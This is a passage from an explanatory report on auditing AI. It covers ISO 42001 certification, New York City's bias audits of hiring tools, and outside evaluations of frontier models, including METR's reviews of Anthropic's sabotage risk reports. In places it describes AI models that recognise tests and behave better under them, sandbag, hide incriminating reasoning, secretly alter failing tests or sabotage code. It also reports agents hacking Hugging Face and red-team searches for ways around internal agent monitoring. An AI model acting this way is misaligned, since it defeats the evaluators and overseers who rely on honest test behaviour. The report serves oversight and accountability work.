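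On the second visit, the auditors check that the company does what its documents describe. They typically interview staff and observe processes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. LRQA's auditors also do what the firm calls functional testing, which checks whether things like committees, risk assessments and complaint handling work, rather than testing the AI itself. For controls that affect the quality of a product, they examine a representative sample, whose size depends on how many AI products the audited company sells or how many people use them.

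A major nonconformity, such as a required element missing altogether, delays the certificate until the auditors have returned and reviewed the correction. For a minor one, the company only has to say how it will fix the problem. LRQA then normally visits every six months and renews the certificate every three years. It warns clients that auditors work from samples, so finding no problem in an area doesn't mean there is none. ISO has issued separate rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025).

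Suppose the maker of the résumé screener has a procedure that requires a bias test before every release. An auditor might pick three of last year's releases and ask for the test reports and the signatures approving them. If they are all there, the company followed its procedure. The auditor could object if the company had left bias out of its risk assessment, because LRQA expects clients to show that they have assessed relevant risks. But LRQA's description doesn't require the auditor to run the screener, and the test reports could all be complete and signed even if the test measured bias poorly.

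This is why the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and not the behaviour of any model. According to a table by BSI (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers to carry out design, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and lets the company select its controls.

Companies' own descriptions of their certificates reflect the same limit. ServiceNow, a business software company, says its certificate covers only the management system supporting its AI products, in accordance with a specific version of its statement of applicability. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it had put in place a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Neither statement includes an error rate or a test result for a model.

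A 42001 audit leaves the company more freedom than the Carnegie Mellon framework does to decide what good practice means, and it mainly covers the organisation rather than one system. A company could have a certified management system and a badly planned product, especially if the product lay outside the certificate's scope. However, LRQA's auditors return twice a year and can start the process of withdrawing a certificate, while the Carnegie Mellon framework is still a prototype.

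### Whether good process leads to good results

Judging an AI system by a process review means assuming that better processes tend to produce better systems. Kim and colleagues call this premise widely accepted, but they did not try to establish a causal link, which they say would take long studies across several fields.

The premise is more convincing for some processes than for others. A team that never compares its model's results for younger and older applicants is unlikely to notice age bias, and a company with no way of switching a model off will respond slowly when it causes harm. These missing processes lead to bad results in only a step or two, whereas many steps, any of which can fail, separate a well-drafted AI policy from a fair decision about one applicant.

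Poor consultation came before the document-tagging tool failed, which seems to support the premise. But the interviewees already knew how the project had ended, and people looking back on a failure can usually find a mistake that explains it. A fair test would also include projects that succeeded despite poor consultation and projects that failed despite good consultation.

A correlation between good process and good results would not prove that the process caused the results. A rich company can afford both careful documentation and skilled engineers, and the engineers might be what makes its products work. Grading may also weaken the correlation, because a company that knows the rubric can improve its paperwork without changing what its developers do. Kim and colleagues call this danger performative compliance, and suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would help,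 since it would put a company's reputation at stake.

Brown gives the example of an organisation with excellent governance documents that deploys a biased hiring model, and says a management-system audit won't catch the bias. He also reports on the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The large accounting firms could handle most of the requirements, which concerned procedure, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. But they struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved, largely because no one had issued criteria for it. Assessors may therefore examine process because they know how to, whether or not it is the best guide to harm.

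Some uses of a process review don't depend on the premise. If a bias test has shown that a screener rejects too many older applicants, a process review may find the cause, perhaps a training set of mostly young past hires. Some findings also matter in their own right, for example that a rejected applicant has no way to challenge the decision.

To test whether their framework improves AI systems, Kim and colleagues propose a randomised study, lasting several years, that would compare organisations acting on its recommendations with organisations using other methods. A simpler start would be to grade the processes behind many systems and see whether the grades predict results that other people have measured. The matrix's own outcome grades would not be enough, because the same assessor grades both processes and outcomes, and a good impression of the team could raise both sets of grades. Many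 of the outcome grades also concern plans and records rather than measured results. For the résumé screener, a better measure would be how many qualified applicants it turned away.

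## Examining what a system does

An outcome test measures what an AI system does, either by feeding it inputs or by analysing decisions the system has already made. It can show that a résumé screener rejects too many older applicants but not why, and it covers only the outcomes that someone chose to measure.

New York City has required outcome tests of hiring tools since 2023, and several research teams have studied the results. Outside evaluators also test the most capable general-purpose models, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

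### New York City's bias audits

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

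New York City's AI hiring law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the agency's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same résumé screener, and only one would need an audit.

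The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a screener advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, and the men's is 1.00. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

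US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, but a ratio of 0.70 would invite scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that an employer that publishes a low ratio has met its obligation and can keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the published figure to support a claim.

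The employer chooses and hires the auditor, but the auditor must be independent. Under the Rules of the City of New York, auditors are disqualified if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They are also disqualified if, during the audit, they work for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

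Local Law 144 doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Under the final rule (DCWP, 2023), auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants.

The ratio also can't show whether a tool picks good workers. A screener that chose people at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. For tools that give scores, the median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Equal shares of men and women might score above the median while few women reach the top tenth. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the audit will show equal rates for men and women even though most of the interviews go to men.

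Vendors often hold data from many employers, and New York City lets auditors pool it. Under the Rules of the City of New York, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide discrimination. For example, two employers might each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. At one, the screener advances 50% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants, and at the other it does the reverse. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.60, but in the pooled data both groups have a selection rate of 40% and the ratio is 1.00.

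*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications assessed by pymetrics, a vendor that tests applicants through online games. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the vendor's tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper also examined each position separately, because US guidelines treat discrimination job by job. About 11% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so the true figures could differ.

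A hiring tool is also only one step in a longer process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and then draw up shortlists by hand. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the women's ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data, so no analysis of selection rates could have shown how the process treated them.

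The vendor did not disclose how its platform matched candidates, and the agency's staff kept no record of why they included or excluded anyone. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gaps but not how much the software contributed to them.

### How the law has worked

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers about anything the students had missed. They counted 18 employers with a published audit report and 13 with a notice to candidates.

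The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was not important enough in its decisions to count. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't, because they don't know which employers the law covers. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Later writers have sometimes missed this distinction. Galdón-Clavell, for example, cites the 5% figure as a share of "covered employers". The finding is also limited because the sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates and the law was only a few months old.

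The reports employers published were mostly favourable. After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine of the ratios were below 0.80. This may reflect which audits employers publish more than how the tools perform. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. A lawyer might well advise against posting them, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and a published low ratio could support a much more expensive discrimination claim.

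*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, covered all 116 bias audits the team could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the earlier study counted individual ratios, while this one counted audits with any low ratio, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

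In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*). In the earlier example, the screener advanced 28 of 100 women. If there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 28 ÷ 120, about 23%, to 48 ÷ 120, or 40%. With the men's rate held at 40%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.00.

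By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed their missing data could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with the tools' real decisions. The city allows auditors to use "test data" when there aren't enough past decisions to analyse, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one of those reports used scores from a random number generator, which would tend to produce equal results for every group whatever the tool did.

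Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about the law between July and December 2023, after sending 42 invitations. The interviewees generally liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. Vendors often held the data and had no duty to provide it, because the law binds only employers. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", but said they would not do so. Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split between men and women.

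The interviewees also disagreed about who could be an auditor. Some thought an auditor could advise the client on fixing the tool, while others thought advice ruled out independence. A few employers had used their own staff from another department, which seems to conflict with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer. The study relies on interviewees' accounts of their own work, and not every firm with a published audit took part. But its findings about data are consistent with the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues later found in the audits themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the rules, which largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

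Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

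All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review can't show how many others should have done so. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

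The agency may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but they would still leave out age and disability and have no pass mark. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

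### Outside tests of frontier models

An auditor of a hiring tool can often analyse thousands of past decisions, all of the same kind. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Its evaluators must choose a few tasks from a practically unlimited number, and they can't wait for real cases of the most serious harms.

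Evaluators run some tests to measure capability, for example by asking the model to break into a simulated computer network and recording how often it succeeds. Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether a coding agent that can't fix a program will secretly change the tests the program is failing. Evaluators also attack the safeguards by rewording requests that the model has refused.

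A low score on a capability test is hard to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or the evaluator may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong software tools. When a model succeeds, the evaluator knows it has the ability, at least under those conditions. The evaluator's access also matters, since some evaluators see only the model's answers and others can study its internal workings.

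Developers publish many test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information about frontier models rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. A reader who sees a 5% success rate for breaking into a network, for example, would need to know whether the model had one attempt at each network or fifty, and whether the version tested was the one on sale. Developers can also influence when outside assessors test a model, what they examine and what they publish.

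### When a model recognises a test

A résumé screener normally gives the same résumé the same score whether an applicant or an auditor submits it. Evaluators can't assume that a frontier model will treat users and auditors alike, because it can detect clues about who is using it and why.

In August 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). AI lab employees run many of the tests, so the models may look more careful in testing than they are with the public.

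Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning traces (the intermediate text before an answer) that they recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a newer model failed to notice a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

The experiment was about recognising a person, which is not quite the same as recognising a test. A small average effect also wouldn't change most scores much, but it matters more when an evaluator is looking for rare but serious misbehaviour, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could go through the evaluation without showing it.

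Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model tends to sabotage code, and has a test that would expose the tendency 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. Now suppose a model with this tendency would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did. The test would then expose the tendency only 45% of the time, and a pass would leave the chance at about 12%. A failure would be as alarming as before, since a model that sabotages code during a test has shown that it will do so.

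One response is to study what models do in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real conversations don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. A model has less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use, but an evaluator who waits for a dangerous request to appear may find it only after the harm has happened. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve the wider problem.

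### True results that mislead

Even if a model behaves the same way when tested as it does elsewhere, people can draw the wrong conclusion from the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial or simplified object of study, such as one component, as enough to judge the risk from a whole system or company. To avoid this, they want assessors to examine the whole company, including its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. The examples below show several forms of the error and are hypothetical unless they name a study.

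A company can mislead by having outsiders test only its safest system. It might sell one model as a consumer chatbot with filters that block dangerous requests, and as a service for software developers with the filters turned off. An evaluator who tests the chatbot may correctly report that it refuses to help make a weapon. If the company then says that its AI refuses such requests, the claim is false for the developer service. The company might also use a third version internally that has even fewer restrictions and that no outsider has tested.

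Configuration drift happens when people keep relying on a result after the system has changed. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that an AI assistant never reveals customers' addresses. In April the company rewrites the assistant's instructions and connects it to a delivery database, and in May a customer gets someone else's address from it. The March report was accurate, and the underlying model may not have changed. When Gerchick and colleagues compared New York's 2023 and 2024 bias audits of the same tools, they often could not tell whether a tool had changed, because the reports gave no version number or similar information.

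Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. One AI model might summarise emails accurately, while a separate program makes payments whenever it gets a valid instruction. Each could pass its own test. But if a company connects them, a fraudster can send an email containing a payment instruction, which the model passes on and the program carries out.

An audit of one stage of a hiring process can miss a disparity in the process as a whole. Suppose there are three stages, and at each one women pass at 90% of the rate at which men pass. Each stage is above the four-fifths benchmark, but the ratios multiply, so women get through the whole process at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the men's rate, which is below the benchmark. An auditor who examined only the software at one stage would correctly report a ratio of 0.90.

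The last error is to assume that a company with a secure product is also secure internally. Evaluators might spend weeks trying and failing to get past a chatbot's safeguards, while the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on a server that a contractor can reach with a single password. A thief who stole the password could copy the weights, run the model elsewhere and remove the safeguards.

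## Access to evidence and the confidence it supports

To find out whether a developer keeps its model's weights on a badly protected server, which sending messages to the chatbot won't reveal, an assessor needs security records, interviews with staff or an inspection of the server. The company decides which of these the assessor gets. When the available evidence doesn't bear on a claim, the assessor must take the claim on trust or leave it out of the conclusion.

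### Access to the model

With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs to a model and sees only the outputs, as a customer does. This is enough to check some claims about behaviour, such as that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, at least for the prompts the assessor tries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists several advantages: the system is easy to query repeatedly, the method works whatever is inside the system, and the results show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is smaller if the model can recognise a test. The assessor also has to trust that customers get the same model, and can't conclude from a few weeks of failed attempts that a dangerous ability is absent.

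Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The assessor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, its raw reasoning before an answer, or some of its activations, which are the numbers it computes along the way. Raw reasoning can help show whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it chose not to, but the assessor has to trust that the developer has not edited the reasoning or trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. Definitions of grey-box access also vary. Brundage and colleagues group reasoning and probabilities with black-box access, so a list of what the assessor saw is more informative than the label "grey-box".

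White-box access gives an assessor the model's weights, architecture, training data and all other internal components. The assessor can look for internal signs that the model has detected a test, and can fine-tune a copy (train it a little further) to see whether a hidden ability appears. But complete access to one model doesn't show how the company uses it, or whether the company has a more dangerous one.

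The version of the model that assessors test matters as well as the depth of their access. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the assessor doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to have versions without the usual safeguards, so they can see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

### Documents, staff and records

Internal documents let an assessor compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and listed a figure above two as plausible. An assessor who reads such documents still has to trust that they are complete and that staff do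 what the documents describe.

Assessors can check the second of these through interviews. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This is an exaggeration, since an auditor could find the Anthropic discrepancy by reading documents. But an engineer can tell the assessor which documents people follow. The assessor then depends on the engineer being candid and on the company not having picked only its happiest employees for interview.

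Logs are automatic records of what software did. An assessor can use them to confirm that a company ran a safety test on the date it claims and got the score it reported. An assessor who sees only a sample has to assume that the rest are similar and that nobody has altered the logs.

Records of computing use can help assessors determine whether the company has models it hasn't mentioned. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a large amount that the company can't account for might point to an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues call tracking this use "compute accounting". It is technically difficult, and they expect assessors at the lower levels of assurance to take the company's figures on trust.

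### The case against relying on black-box access

Early outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, in which assessors can only send prompts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough, because it leaves assessors to look for weaknesses largely by trial and error. With white-box access, which lets them see inside the model, they can mount much stronger attacks by calculating which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer. They can also study why the model gave an answer, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that prompting misses.

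Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Assessors could use this material to examine how the developer built the model and to target their own tests better. Casper and colleagues also called on assessors to state what access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence when the assessor had less access.

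Their argument for deeper access applies mostly when an assessor finds no problem. If an assessor gets a working recipe for a nerve agent through an ordinary chat window, the problem is real, and deeper access would add little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, calls black-box access the necessary minimum but does not specify when an assessor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions might suggest.

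Access improved slowly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 still had only the access of an ordinary user, though a few government institutes had seen models' reasoning and internal documents. A few assessors got much more access in 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. So the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted seems to have spread faster than access to weights and activations.

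### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The table gives the main features of each level, with the researchers' January 2026 estimates of costs and readiness dates. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

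| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning and probabilities; some filters can be switched off | Signed statements, organisation chart, a few internal documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, computing records | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
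| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Anything the auditor wants to examine and all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

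At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some limited red teaming and reads what the company provides. This can reveal abilities that standard tests detect, basic failures in safeguards and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It won't reveal abilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out, undisclosed models or anything the company deliberately hides, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. In the paper's example, the auditor concludes that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call this an audit.

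An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) and compares decision records with official policy. The auditor also uses statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the model under examination is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they can miss hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample. For example, an AAL-2 auditor might conclude that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one particular deployment.

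At AAL-3, the auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them, while software monitors the models for changes in behaviour and for undisclosed training. This should reveal most concealment. The auditor could then report, for example, that computing records confirm there were no secret training runs above an agreed size. The remaining risk is that someone has compromised the monitoring or tampered with the hardware before it arrived.

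AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several teams with no shared dependencies check one another's results, make surprise visits and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing power. The auditor might conclude that a company has kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion, though completely new methods could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

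The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels are most useful for showing what an auditor could have missed. They are harder to apply as labels because each combines duration, access, methods and rules about the auditor's independence. For example, if a company opened its files to an auditor for months but allowed only black-box access to the model, the audit would not fit AAL-1 or AAL-2 well.

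### METR's first review at Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count a review that METR published in October 2025 among the first AAL-1 audits. (Three of their paper's many authors worked at METR.) METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. The report concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible.

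METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the passages it planned to redact. Anthropic also shared an internal team's review of the report, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

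METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. These included that no one had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that the reasoning METR saw was the original text and not a summary. METR asked Anthropic to make its answers visible to its own employees, who might notice a false one, but METR could not publish the answers.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not read them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. One interview is a weak check on a company of that size. METR also received estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It could not directly verify these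 estimates, which mattered for judging how much more capable Opus 4 was likely to be.

The most useful result came from a follow-up question about Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and harmless-looking reasoning is then poor evidence of harmless aims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer was apparently an honest mistake, the kind an AAL-1 audit can catch, but METR would have had little chance of catching a deliberate lie that the company stuck to.

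METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and made no changes.

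### Later reviews and the search for an AAL-2 audit

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. It disclosed in one answer that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

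METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. Much of the reassurance came from something anyone could observe, since METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR lists several further engagements in 2026, including two in which outsiders tested a company's safeguards by attacking them. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

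In the deepest engagement so far, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

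METR used the same access to check one of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

This work resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of documents and interviews. METR calls it a "high-access" assessment, not an AAL-2 audit, and it concentrated on the pace of research and the associated risks. An AAL-2 audit would cover safety and security practices more broadly, including whether the company followed its own release procedures. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says that the think tank behind the AAL proposal is not mainly trying to be an auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. As of early December 2026, no one appears to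 have published an assessment that claims to meet AAL-2, although its proposers expected the level to be practical by the middle of the year.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Developers object that deep access puts their secrets at risk. An assessor might leak a model's weights, and a competitor could save months of research by learning how the developer trained the model. Brundage and colleagues take the objection seriously, noting that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some material, and that companies that share an auditor may fear it will leak their secrets to each other.

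Attackers also target assessors. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

One way to protect confidential information is to limit who can see it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal confidential information. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, whose members can see the other company's confidential information but take no part in decisions where they might exploit it.

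A company can also keep the material on its premises or on devices it monitors. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. The investigation took six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days and invited the investigators back twice because of gaps in the data, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report. Working on site makes it harder to leak data, but it lets the company decide how long the assessors stay and what they can open.

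A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that can process data without showing it to the person operating the machine. In principle, an assessor could use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The questions need to stay secret because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that no customer used.

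All these arrangements control what the assessor can take away. The company may also want to control what the assessor publishes, and that objection is harder to answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

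Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic would let them publish their findings but could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some details would help attackers. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything inside an AI company, and an outsider can't tell whether a redaction is justified unless the assessor is free to comment on it. METR did so in its 2025 review, judging Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

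### When a company refuses access

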